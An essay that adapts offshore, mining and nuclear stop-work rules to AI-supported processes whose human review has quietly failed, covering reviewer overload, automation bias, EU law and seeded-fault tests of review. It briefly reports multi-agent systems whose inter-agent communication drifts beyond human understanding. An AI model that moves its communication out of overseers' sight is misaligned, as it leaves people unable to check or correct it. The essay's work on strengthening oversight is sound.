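# Stop-work authority for AI-supported processes whose human review has stopped working

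## What stop-work authority is and when human review stops being a check

Stop-work authority is a person's recognised power to halt work they judge dangerous, without reprisal for using it. It comes from industries where work can kill people. US federal regulations on offshore work, published online in the eCFR, grant it to all personnel. The same idea could apply to AI-supported processes, in which an AI system produces or recommends something and a person is responsible for checking it before it takes effect. Loan decisions, scan reports and software changes can all be handled this way.

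Software now shows the difficulty most plainly. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a developer at a large multinational company who reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase that a colleague reads before they go in. Now that AI helps write them, they are so large and arrive so fast that he realized he could spend "8 hours a day on nothing but code reviews". He built an AI agent that gathers and ranks comments on the requests into a report, which he goes through himself. He is reluctant to let the agent run without him because reviewing is his main way of knowing what is happening in the product.

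Suppose a reviewer in the same position has no such agent, and thirty requests arrive in one day, each needing half an hour of careful reading, or fifteen hours in total. By evening the log shows thirty approvals, but not which requests she read carefully and which she skimmed. A meaningful review is one done by someone with the competence, time, information and power to find a serious error and change the outcome. She may well have the competence, but she did not have the time, and the process went ahead anyway.

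### A visible danger and a lost safeguard

Stop-work rules developed around dangers that anyone on site can see, such as a crane about to fall. The person who calls a halt can point at the crane, and everyone can see when it has been secured. The offshore rule accordingly applies when there is an "imminent risk or danger".

When human review stops working, there is no obvious sign of it. Reviewers still approve incoming changes, and most of those changes are fine because they would have been fine without review. The process has lost a safeguard, but this causes harm only when the work contains a serious error that a working review would have caught.

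In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 changes, 20 contain a serious fault. If reviewers catch 15 of the faults, 5 get through and the log shows 985 approvals. If they catch only 3, 17 get through and the log shows 997 approvals. The only sign of the failure is that rejections fell from 15 to 3, and a manager would see the same drop if the AI had improved.

A similar ambiguity appears in the records of a company that He, Agarwal and colleagues followed for 28 months in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). Substantive human review fell from 39% to 21% of changes, while the share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly. They take the slight decline as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects and incidents.

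A process that never depended on human review loses nothing when the review stops working. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that approves some changes with no human reader, and reports that developers reverted those changes a third as often as others. The comparison favors the pipeline because it picks out low-risk changes to begin with. The loss of review is dangerous when a process's owners still count the review among their protections. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) puts the burden of proof on those owners and holds that stating that a human is in the loop does not show that the system is under meaningful supervision.

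Stop-work authority that depends on someone noticing danger will mostly go unused when human review has stopped working, because there is so little to notice. The stop rule therefore also needs a trigger, meaning stated evidence that requires people to halt the process whether or not anyone feels alarmed.

### Too much to check, too hard to understand, or no power to refuse

The Tuesday reviewer had too much to check. This failure is the easiest to foresee because volume can be counted. Adams and colleagues report that over one year the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% and the lines of code in each human-submitted change rose by about 106%. If those two figures can be multiplied, each developer now submits roughly three times as much code for review. Some large groups had thousands of reviews pending. In the survey that Newman and colleagues ran alongside their interviews,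 56% of respondents said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted authoring began, while 22% said it had become easier. Using AI to help with reviewing was not associated with less difficulty keeping up.

More time would solve that reviewer's problem, but it would help much less if the reviewer could not understand the work. Another interviewee described an AI change that fixed the reported problem but would have broken the way nearly everybody viewed their mail. The team realised this only after the change had gone in. Such a change can pass its tests, so the reviewer needs to know the surrounding system well enough to foresee effects elsewhere. Asking a change's author used to help, but 49% of respondents told Newman and colleagues that they now more often meet authors who cannot explain or justify a change, while 26% meet them less often.

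Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figure deserves some caution. Manheim and Homewood argue, more basically, that further review can catch what a fallible reader missed by accident but cannot make up for a lack of the understanding needed to find that type of failure. They do not consider real-time oversight of AI code changes in complex systems meaningful, because even the people developing the system often do not understand what a change will do. This lack of understanding may be worse where AI agents work with one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, examine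 several failures, including communication between agents that drifts until humans can no longer understand it.

A reviewer can also have the time and understanding to judge a decision but still be unable to say no. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person approves a decision the computer has already made, in a process that nobody designed to respect that person's judgement. They call the result a "veneer of human oversight". The evidence from software development is milder and shows pressure to approve. One interviewee said that code authors are in a rush and "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned a need to merge three changes a week, the sort of number that may count in a performance review. Developers in the same study still block changes, so they can refuse, though doing so has probably become harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*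 (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act asks for overseers who can intervene, override the system and disregard its outputs. A reviewer may formally hold all of those rights but stop using them if every refusal delays her team and counts against her.

The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Hiring more reviewers doesn't help if none of them can follow the work, and training doesn't help a reviewer whose manager routinely overrules their refusals.

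### Why careful people still miss errors

Even a reviewer with time, knowledge and authority is open to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so expertise reduced the drop but did not prevent it. The AI product did not exist, and these percentages will not carry over to a working clinic,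 but the readers were trained and were looking directly at evidence that should have corrected them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a second simulated study, of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the baseline. It also reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, so a reviewer is most inclined to approve the work she cannot follow. Automation bias also includes failing to act because the AI gave no prompt, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes from following wrong advice. The developer with the ranked report runs this second risk whenever his agent ranks a serious problem low or misses it.

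Automation bias can affect a reviewer from the first day. Vigilance declines more slowly, because the machine is usually right. For a reviewer who meets one serious fault in 500 items, close reading changes nothing in the other 499. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness fade, so the operator is least ready when something goes wrong. They also describe approval fatigue, in which people who must approve one prompt after another stop attending to what they approve. A better AI can therefore make for a worse process. If the AI in the earlier example had made only 10 serious faults instead of 20, and its reviewers had relaxed enough to catch just 2 of them, 8 would have got through where 5 did before. This example is not a prediction. *AI Agents Push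 Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and part of its evidence on AI agents consists of users' own accounts. Decades of research on automation support the direction of the effect, but each office would have to measure its size.

### What a halt stops

Rejecting an output sends back a single loan decision or code change, while the process continues. A developer in the study by Newman and colleagues described blocking a pull request and getting a very similar one a month later. Halting a process means deciding that no further output of that kind takes effect until someone with the authority allows it. The AI may keep producing drafts in the meantime, as long as none of them takes effect.

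Switching off the model is different from stopping the process, and is often the wrong response. The same model may support a dozen other processes where human review works well. And if review has failed because nobody can keep up with the reading, replacing the model with a competitor's won't fix it.

Meta's arrangements show the levels side by side. A tool there writes code changes from runbooks, which are stored instructions for one type of change. The automated reviewer does not approve a change if it finds any sign of risk. Engineers can pause the automation for a use case that has led to a safety incident. They also permanently bar individual runbooks from putting changes in without human review, and a runbook with a history of reverts will be barred even if another that makes identical changes is not. Adams and colleagues list the conditions a runbook must meet before its changes may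 skip human review, including a low rate of human rejection over the previous 60 days. A runbook whose reviewers had stopped reading would meet that condition as easily as one that made no mistakes. The list also requires no production incidents and few reverts, which guards against this, but only after the harm has come to light.

A halted process needs a safe state, a condition in which people can leave it without causing new harm. For code, this may simply mean that unmerged changes wait in a queue while the existing version keeps running. The safe state is not always this simple, and it can stop being safe even if nobody changes it. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that responds to a fault by pulling over and awaiting instructions. That works as long as someone is there to notice, but it may fail once the owner uses the car for deliveries with nobody inside.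 Some work, such as repairing a security hole or reading an urgent scan, cannot wait in a queue. It needs a fallback, another way of getting the essential work done, perhaps by people working without the AI and at a much lower volume.

Restart authority is the power to decide that halted work may resume. It often belongs to someone other than the person who stopped the work, because recognizing a problem and confirming that it has been fixed can require different knowledge. For a crane, the knowledge needed for each is fairly similar. It differs more for human review, where an empty queue is little evidence that the problem has been fixed, because the same reviewers may soon face just as many cases again.

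Anyone drafting a stop rule for an AI-supported process therefore has to decide what the review protects and whether anything else protects it too. They have to specify what evidence would show that this protection has been lost, because the ordinary record may look normal or even improved. They also have to name who may stop the process and who must, including when stopping it will make that person's own team miss a deadline. They have to decide what happens to items already in the queue, items that took effect while the review was failing, and work that cannot wait. Finally, they have to decide who may restart the process and what that person must have seen first.

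## How offshore, mining and nuclear rules define the power to stop

US law provides several ways to stop dangerous work. Some depend on a person noticing a danger and stopping the work. Others take effect when a safeguard falls below a stated minimum, even if everyone on site feels safe. This section starts with the offshore rule because it covers the whole sequence from stop to restart in a few short clauses.

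### Offshore, everyone may stop the work and one person restarts it

The eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* requires offshore operators to run a documented safety program. Under section 250.1930 of title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, that program must give all personnel the authority to stop work, or to decline a task, when an imminent risk or danger exists. Personnel include contracted workers, so a welder hired for a week has the same authority to stop work as a supervisor. The rule also makes workers responsible for stopping work when they see such a danger.

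The offshore rules define an imminent risk or danger as any condition, activity or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Despite the word "imminent", this definition sets no time limit. It requires a reasonable expectation of harm rather than proof, which makes sense because someone standing under a swinging load can't wait for proof. The list of harms transfers poorly to other settings. A wrongly refused loan causes no direct physical or environmental harm, so a bank that copied the offshore wording would give its staff a power they could almost never use.

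Workers must have this authority "without fear of reprisal". The section sets out no consequence for an employer who retaliates, though the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the offshore safety regulator, can penalize an operator whose program doesn't meet the rules.

Anyone who is told to stop must comply immediately. The person in charge of the work must then make sure it stops safely and in an orderly way. This division matters because the worker who spots the danger may not know how to shut the job down. Similarly, a bank reviewer could halt AI-supported loan approvals without knowing what should happen to half-processed applications, as long as someone else is responsible for handling them.

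Work may resume when the person with "ultimate work authority" determines that the danger "does not exist or no longer exists". "Does not exist" covers false alarms, so a worker who turns out to be wrong has still used the procedure as intended. The decision to resume must be recorded in writing as soon as practicable. The section requires no written record of the stop itself, so nobody has to fill in a form before calling one.

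Section 250.1931 covers ultimate work authority, the authority to make final decisions about activities and operations on the facility. The operator must have a process for identifying who holds it, and everyone on board must know who that is, including when it passes to someone else. If several facilities work together, such as a mobile drilling unit attached to a platform, one person must hold it over the entire operation. A similar clause would be useful where one team supplies an AI system and another uses its output, since each might otherwise believe that it could approve a restart. However, neither section requires the person who restarts the work to be independent of the production schedule.

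The remaining clauses are meant to ensure that people know the rule. A statement of stop-work procedures goes into every job safety analysis, the written breakdown of a job into steps, hazards and precautions that everyone taking part must sign. The procedures are taught to new personnel at orientation and reviewed at every safety meeting. The operator keeps records of this training for two years. Researchers have studied whether workers actually use the authority.

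The wording of both sections dates from April 2013, and the June 2026 amendments to the same rules did not change it. BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) lists a further planned revision covering cybersecurity, audits and a newer edition of an industry standard. Its description includes no change to stop-work authority.

### A mine inspector's order stands during the appeal

Section 107 of the Mine Act, titled *Procedures to counteract dangerous conditions* in the U.S. Code, empowers a government inspector who finds an imminent danger to order people out of a mine. The inspector determines how much of the mine the danger affects and orders the operator to withdraw everyone from that area, except people exempted by another section of the Act. The rest of the mine can keep working. The order must be in writing, be signed, and describe in detail the conditions that make up the danger.

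Under the mining rule, a halt lasts until an inspector determines that the danger has gone and that "the conditions or practices which caused" it have gone too. The offshore rule requires only that the danger has gone. If the reviewers of an AI-supported process had cleared their queue during a halt but would soon face just as many items again, the offshore test would allow a restart and the mining test would not.

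The operator has 30 days to challenge the order before an independent commission, but neither the commission nor the courts may grant temporary relief, so the area stays closed during the challenge. Miners' representatives can also bring a challenge, including when they think an inspector has lifted an order too soon.

Section 107 also has a slower procedure for conditions that have not yet produced an imminent danger. It applies when existing technology cannot effectively remove those conditions and nobody can give reasonable assurance that continued mining will not make them imminently dangerous. The inspector issues a notice, and the Secretary of Labor investigates further, holds a public hearing if an interested party requests one, and then either cancels the notice or orders people out. Of all these rules, this is perhaps the closest to the case of AI output that no available reviewer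 can understand, where no accident is in sight but nobody can offer much assurance. Its weakness is that work can continue under this procedure until the Secretary decides, and an AI-supported process could put thousands of items into effect in that time.

### The right to refuse stops only one person

Workers in most US industries have neither of these protections. They have a much narrower right to refuse dangerous work, under section 1977.12 of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which FindLaw reproduces. Under that section, workers have no general right to walk off the job because of potentially unsafe conditions, and an employer may ordinarily discipline someone who does.

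It then makes an exception. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces it, divides the exception into five tests in its *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)* (2016). The worker must reasonably fear death or serious injury, refuse in good faith and have no reasonable alternative. The danger must also be too urgent to be removed through official channels, and the worker must, where possible, have first asked the employer to correct it.

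In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether this exception was lawful. Two employees had refused to do maintenance on a wire-mesh screen that protected people below from objects falling off an overhead conveyor. They said the screen was unsafe. It was 20 feet above the factory floor, according to Quimbee's summary of the case. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of their shift and put written reprimands in their files. The Court unanimously upheld the exception.

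The right the Court upheld is limited, however. Employers need not pay for the hours that a worker refuses to work, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981) also notes. Congress had considered and rejected letting the Labor Department temporarily shut down a dangerous plant, much as a mine inspector can close part of a mine. The Court stressed that workers may avoid a danger themselves but may not order the employer to remove it. The regulation does not stop a foreman from asking another worker to do the same task.

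OSHA's own staff have found the five tests hard to apply. In fiscal year 2014, about 22% of the cases discussed at two internal review bodies involved a possible misapplication, though the share among all refusals may be quite different because these cases had already reached review. In one example, an employer fired a laborer about ten minutes after he refused to drive a forklift he said he had never been trained to use. OSHA staff dismissed his complaint because he had not called the agency, without finding out whether he had had time to. OSHA's published guidance is also inconsistent. Under the desk aid for investigators in the 2016 memo, the risk need not be "imminent", but *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, an OSHA page for the public, requires a genuine belief that an imminent danger exists. A stop clause should have one plain test, because if trained investigators get this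 wrong with the file in front of them, a worker who has to decide within minutes is unlikely to do better.

A more basic problem is that the exception protects only people who would themselves be in danger. A loan officer who approves a bad recommendation is physically safe, and so is a radiologist who misreads a scan. Article 13 of the International Labour Organization's Convention 155, a treaty on workplace safety, has the same limit, since it protects workers who leave a situation they reasonably believe threatens their own life or health. The US Seaman's Protection Act goes further. OSHA explains that a seaman may refuse a duty out of a reasonable fear of serious injury to other seamen or the public. Reviewers of AI output would need that wider protection, because their mistakes would nearly always harm other people.

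### A reactor can have to shut down while it is running normally

Nuclear rules base the duty to stop on the state of the equipment. The eCFR's *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36) requires every reactor license to include limits derived from the plant's safety analysis. Some of these are limiting conditions for operation, defined as the "lowest functional capability or performance levels of equipment required for safe operation". When a plant does not meet one of these conditions, its operator must shut down the reactor or follow the remedies that the specifications permit until the condition is met. The newer 10 CFR Part 53, also in the eCFR, gives operators the same two options.

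Reactors have duplicates of their important safety equipment so that a single failure does not leave them unprotected. A letter from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reactor operators explains that the standard specifications preserve this arrangement by requiring all the duplicates to work. If one of two emergency pumps breaks, the operator has a fixed time to repair it, because one more failure would leave the plant with none. The reactor runs normally in the meantime, so a visitor would not notice the fault, and the loss of human review is often just as hard to see.

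In an example from the NRC's *Certificate of Compliance No. 1014*, the operator has 7 days to restore a system that is outside its limit. If that fails, the operator must complete one further action within 12 hours and another within 36 hours, both counted from the same moment.

A default rule also applies when the operator has missed a deadline or the specifications do not cover the situation. The NRC's *Limiting Condition for Operation (LCO) Applicability*, which explains these rules for one reactor design, allows one hour to prepare an orderly shutdown, including time to coordinate with the electricity grid. The NRC's standard wording requires the reactor to reach a lower operating state within 7 hours, a still lower one within 13 and a cold shutdown within 37. The slow pace reduces thermal stress on the cooling system. An office could write a similar schedule for work that people cannot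 safely drop halfway, making the halt compulsory but not immediate.

If the water in the spent fuel pool falls too low while workers are moving fuel, the operator must stop moving fuel but need not shut down the reactor, because the NRC sees no safety benefit in a shutdown. By the same reasoning, if human review fails in one AI-supported process, it may be better to stop that process than to switch off a model that a dozen others also use.

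An operator's duties under a limiting condition begin when someone discovers that the plant does not meet it, so Section 50.36 also requires surveillance, meaning regular tests and inspections that show whether the conditions hold. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, explains that an operator who misses a test date may get extra time before having to treat the equipment as failed. The extra time is not intended for a test that nobody has ever performed. Under the same rule, an office that relies on its reviewers but has never tested whether they find errors would get no extra time before having to treat the review as failed.

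The rules on restarting depend on how serious the breach was. If the plant fails to meet a limiting condition, the operator may resume without asking the regulator once the equipment meets its required minimum again. The operator may also return repaired equipment to service briefly, but only to test it. If the plant exceeds a safety limit, such as the maximum pressure in the reactor, the operator must shut down the reactor, and only the Commission can authorize a restart.

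The nuclear rules allow some flexibility. The NRC's manual describes a program that lets an operator use a risk calculation to justify a longer repair time, up to 30 days. Operators may also deliberately take equipment out of service for testing or maintenance, but not for operational convenience. Anyone who borrows the idea of a limiting condition should expect pressure for similar extensions, and should probably set the maximum before the first request.

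### Personal judgment and stated conditions

| Rule | Who holds the power | Trigger | Duty to comply | Restart | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore stop-work authority | All personnel, including contractors | A condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm | Everyone notified must stop immediately | The person with ultimate work authority, with a written record | No reprisal |
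| Mine withdrawal order | A government inspector | The inspector finds an imminent danger | The operator must withdraw people from the affected area | An inspector, once the danger and its causes have gone | No temporary relief while the operator appeals |
| Right to refuse dangerous work | The individual worker | A reasonable fear of death or serious injury, plus four further tests | None for anyone else | No procedure | No discrimination, but no right to pay for the refused hours |
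| Nuclear limiting condition | Nobody in particular; the duty falls on the plant operator | Equipment falls below its stated minimum | Shut down or follow the permitted remedies by a deadline | The plant operator, once the equipment meets the minimum; after a breach of a safety limit, the Commission | None for individuals in the rule itself |

The offshore stop, the mine order and the right to refuse depend on a person's judgment that something is dangerous, while the nuclear rule depends on a stated condition and applies even if everyone in the control room feels confident. The distinction isn't absolute. The offshore rules also include a stated condition, since they forbid further use of equipment that is outside its manufacturer's limits until the operator has corrected it. Nuclear operators also need judgment to decide whether a damaged component can still do its job, and the NRC's *Operability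 Guidance* refers to a process for making that decision.

A stated condition suits a failed review better than a claim of danger. Under the offshore rule, the reviewer who received thirty code changes in one day would have to claim that the work was dangerous, although every change she had looked at seemed fine. She would in effect be reporting that she had not read some of the changes she approved, and a manager with a deadline could reasonably ask her what was wrong. Under a limiting condition, she would only have to show that the changes needed fifteen hours and she had eight. The process would have failed the condition that morning, before she had approved anything. US law already sets a limit of this kind in at least one field, by capping the number of slides that a laboratory screener may read in a day.

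The nuclear model also offers a step between carrying on and stopping completely. The office could have a day to bring in a second reviewer or cut the number of changes, and would have to stop if it did neither. A rule that does not stop all work at the first shortfall is easier to accept, and people are less likely to look for ways around it.

The numbers in a rule for human review will rest on weaker evidence than those in a rule for reactors. Engineers can work out a reactor pump's minimum performance from an analysis of the accidents it has to prevent, then run the pump to see whether it meets that minimum. Few offices have analyzed how many errors their reviewers must catch, and a reviewer who knows about a test may read more carefully than usual.

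A process can also satisfy every stated condition while its review is failing. For example, a new version of an AI tool might begin to produce changes that reviewers have time to read but cannot follow. The process would still meet a condition on review hours, yet the reviewers might know within days that something was wrong, well before any test of their work was due. The main reason to keep a stop based on judgment alongside the stated conditions is that it lets reviewers act at once, without proof. The offshore clauses on immediate compliance, reprisal and false alarms need little rewriting for this purpose, but the definition of harm has to be expanded to cover people outside the office and to let a reviewer stop the process because she can no longer check the work.

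### Requiring proof that work is safe to start

*Safe To Start*, an offshore industry paper presented through the Society of Petroleum Engineers, argues that stop-work authority comes too late, because many other controls must already have failed by the time a worker has to stop a job. It calls stopping a last resort that is harder to use in practice than people generally suppose. The paper proposes expanding stop-work authority into a "start work safely authority" that would apply to every function in the organization, including those that plan and supply a job long before frontline workers begin.

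The paper developed the idea by re-examining serious events in which an earlier investigation had named a failure to stop work as a direct cause. It worked backwards through each job, treating every department as a barrier, to identify where that barrier had been weak. The aim was to prevent departments from "passing risk along the line". This is a fair criticism of investigations that end with the worker who didn't speak up. However, the evidence that the method prevents accidents is limited to two case studies in which such events became less frequent, and other changes at the same sites could have contributed.

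The offshore rules in the eCFR already require a safety review before a new or significantly modified facility starts up, to confirm, among other things, that procedures are adequate and that operating staff have completed their training. For an AI-supported process, the equivalent would be to show before launch that there are enough reviewers for the expected volume and that they can find serious errors in this type of output. This would shift the burden of proof from the reviewer, who would no longer have to show that the process was dangerous, to the manager, who would have to show that the review worked before running the process. It would also have caught the problem with the thirty code changes at the planning stage, when somebody decided to give a whole team's AI-assisted output to one reader.

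However, a check before launch can't ensure that human review will keep working. The volume of work grows, experienced reviewers leave, and those who stay become less watchful when the AI is usually right. A process that passed in January may have no working review by June, with no new launch to prompt another check. Nuclear plants face the same problem with equipment that wears out. Their specifications restrict moves to a new operating state until the operator completes the required tests, and then require the operator to repeat tests at set intervals for as long as the plant runs.

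## Defining a meaningful review and testing whether it takes place

Regular tests of human review need a standard. Laws on AI and data protection come closest to providing one because they list what a reviewer must be able to do, but they don't specify how to check whether the reviewer did it.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many tools for recruitment, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. The provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its recommendations. They must also be able to interrupt it, with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

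Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A failed review is not in itself a ground for suspension, so a bank whose loan officers had stopped reading the cases they review would first have to conclude that this made the system a risk.

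Neither article applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed both in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers those intended for public authorities. The amendment keeps the deployer's duty to provide competent overseers, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An ordinary code-review tool is unlikely to count as high-risk, so neither article would probably help the developer with thirty changes to read in a day.

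Data-protection law already addresses whether human review is meaningful. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest solely on automated processing. A company might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve", but under guidelines that European data-protection authorities revised in 2018, human oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar test into statute, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

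The EU's Court of Justice came closest to a measurable test in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. It held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. None of these rules sets a reading time, a catch rate or a share of overruled outputs at which review has failed. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) similarly argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Article 14 does not specify well how much an overseer must understand. An office that wants to halt a process when review fails therefore has to choose its own threshold.

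### Measuring the conditions

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This is the right goal, but testing for it is slow because serious errors are rare and some take months to surface. An office can check much sooner whether conditions allow its reviewers to catch errors. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) pairs each condition for effective review with an indicator. The article reports no experiment, so these pairings are proposals. The table adapts them and adds an indicator for the power to refuse.

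| Condition | Indicator | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on seeded faults when the reviewer works without AI and without hurry | Reviewers miss serious faults even with ample time |
| Time | Reviewer time available against the time needed | Less time is available than the work needs |
| Information | A check of past decisions for missing evidence | Reviewers decided without the source documents |
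| Judgment formed first | Share of decisions with a judgment on record before the AI's recommendation appeared, and how often the two differ | The two never differ, although the AI is known to make errors |
| Vigilance | Catch rate during ordinary work, and override rate against the AI's error rate | The catch rate falls, or overrides are far rarer than errors |
| Power to refuse | What happened to refused items, and how long a practice halt takes | Managers reverse refusals without giving a reason |

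Comparing two of these rows helps locate the problem. If reviewers catch 90% of seeded faults in an unhurried test but 40% on a normal working day, they have the skill but something about the working day prevents them from using it. If they catch 40% in both, giving them more time won't help much.

### The catch rate and what it leaves out

A seeded fault is a known error that someone places among real items to see whether reviewers find it. If they find 30 of 40, their catch rate is 75%. An office can't calculate this rate from its ordinary log, because nobody knows how many real errors reviewers missed. The catch rate is probably the most direct evidence an office can get, but it is easy to overinterpret.

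A test that plants errors in the AI's work covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. A wrong date in a contract is easy to invent, but a code change that fixes the reported bug and breaks a distant part of the product is much harder, and reviewers are more likely to miss it. If nobody in the office can follow the AI's work, nobody there can write realistic errors to plant in it.

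Ghanem proposes measuring this gap with what he calls the coincident-failure ratio, ρ. It is the share of the AI's own errors that reviewers miss, divided by the share of independently seeded faults that they miss. A ratio of 1 means the seeded faults accurately show how often reviewers miss the AI's errors. A ratio above 1 means reviewers miss a larger share of the AI's errors than of the seeded faults.

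The mathematics comes from older work on software reliability. Let b be the chance that the AI gets a particular item wrong and t the chance that the reviewer misses the error. Averaged over all items, the share that goes out wrong is

E[b·t] = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t).

Multiplying the two average rates gives the right answer only if the last term, the covariance, is zero. The covariance is positive when items that are hard for the AI are also hard for the reviewer.

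Suppose half of an office's items are easy and half are hard. On the easy items, the AI errs 1% of the time and reviewers miss 10% of the errors. On the hard items, the AI errs 9% of the time and reviewers miss 70% of the errors. Multiplying the averages, 5% and 40%, gives an estimate of 20 items in every 1,000 going out wrong. The actual number is 32, which is 1.6 times the estimate (ρ = 1.6), because most of the errors are in the hard half, where reviewers miss more of them. Planted test errors spread evenly over both halves would show a catch rate of 60%, but reviewers catch only 36% of the AI's own errors.

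The best errors to plant are therefore ones the same AI has already made, which an office can collect from complaints, incidents and second readings. Even these are somewhat too easy to catch, since they are all errors that somebody eventually found. The collection also goes out of date, and Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever the model changes.

Seeding also changes how people read. If real faults turn up once in 500 items and seeds once in 50, reviewers have far more to find. Ghanem treats this as a benefit because it keeps them in practice. However, the catch rate is measured while seeds are present, and it may fall once the office stops planting them.

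Reviewers can raise their scores without reviewing more carefully. They may learn to recognize test items by a missing file history or an odd submission time. They can also reject everything that looks doubtful, which catches more faults but sends back a lot of good work. Ghanem's test sets include matched items without faults, so an office can also count false alarms. He advises keeping the sets confidential and rotating them. Managers can raise scores even more easily, for example by planting obvious faults or mentioning that it is test week. Someone outside the production team should choose the faults and plant enough of them that the result isn't due to chance.

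### Keeping seeded faults out of use

A reviewer who misses a seeded fault approves it, so an office must prevent the fault from taking effect. The safest method is to keep it out of the live system. A hospital can show radiologists an anonymized scan from a patient whose diagnosis was settled years ago, using a copy of the reading queue where filed reports have no effect. Airport X-ray software can project the image of a weapon onto the picture of a real bag and tell the screener it was a test immediately after the decision. The weapon is only an image, so missing it lets nothing dangerous through.

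A separate test queue has the drawback that people may notice it and read more carefully. If the office wants to test ordinary reading, the seeds have to travel through the live queue, and the safeguard must work even if every reviewer misses them. One workable arrangement has four steps:

1. Before a seed enters the queue, its keeper records its identifier in a register that reviewers cannot see.
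2. The software that puts approved work into effect checks every item against the register and blocks any match, whatever the reviewer decided. If it can't reach the register, it releases nothing.
3. Once the reviewer has decided, the system identifies the seed and removes it, so that nobody builds on it or acts on it.
4. At the end of the shift the keeper accounts for every seed. If one is missing, the office stops releasing work until someone finds it.

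The office should first test the block with a harmless item, then choose faults that would do little damage if the block failed. A loan application from a made-up person is fairly safe, because there is no account to pay the money into. A security hole in proposed code is riskier even if it is never merged, because a colleague or an AI tool could copy it while the proposal is open. Such faults belong in a separate copy of the codebase.

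Reviewers should know that the office plants faults, but not when. If missing a planted fault hurts a reviewer's performance rating, reviewers will put their effort into spotting planted faults, so it is better to use the results to judge the process rather than individuals. Twenty planted faults a week, at half an hour each, take up ten hours of reviewers' time, which the office must include when it works out how many reviewers it needs.

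### Review time and the override rate

To measure the time needed for a review, the office has competent reviewers check a sample at full depth, without hurry, and records how long they take. The coverage ratio is the time available divided by the time needed to review all the work. The developer who had eight hours for fifteen hours of reading had a ratio of 0.53, so she cannot have read everything at full depth.

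A ratio above 1 proves much less, because reviewers may have enough time and not use it. Time logs have the same weakness, because an item can be open without anyone reading it, and reviewers can leave items open deliberately to inflate their times. Averages can also hide rushed reviews. A reviewer might spend ten minutes on a typical change, which is enough, and the same ten minutes on one that needs two hours. It is better to compare the time spent with the time needed for each item, at least for the largest ones. Managers can raise the ratio by lowering the estimate of the time needed, so that estimate should come from someone who isn't responsible for output and should change only after a new measurement.

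The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change. It means little alone, but combined with the AI's error rate it gives an upper limit on the catch rate. If an AI gets 40 of every 1,000 cases wrong and reviewers override 3, they caught at most 3 of the 40 errors (7.5%), and fewer if any override was wrong. In the extreme case, Ghanem says, a person who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing.

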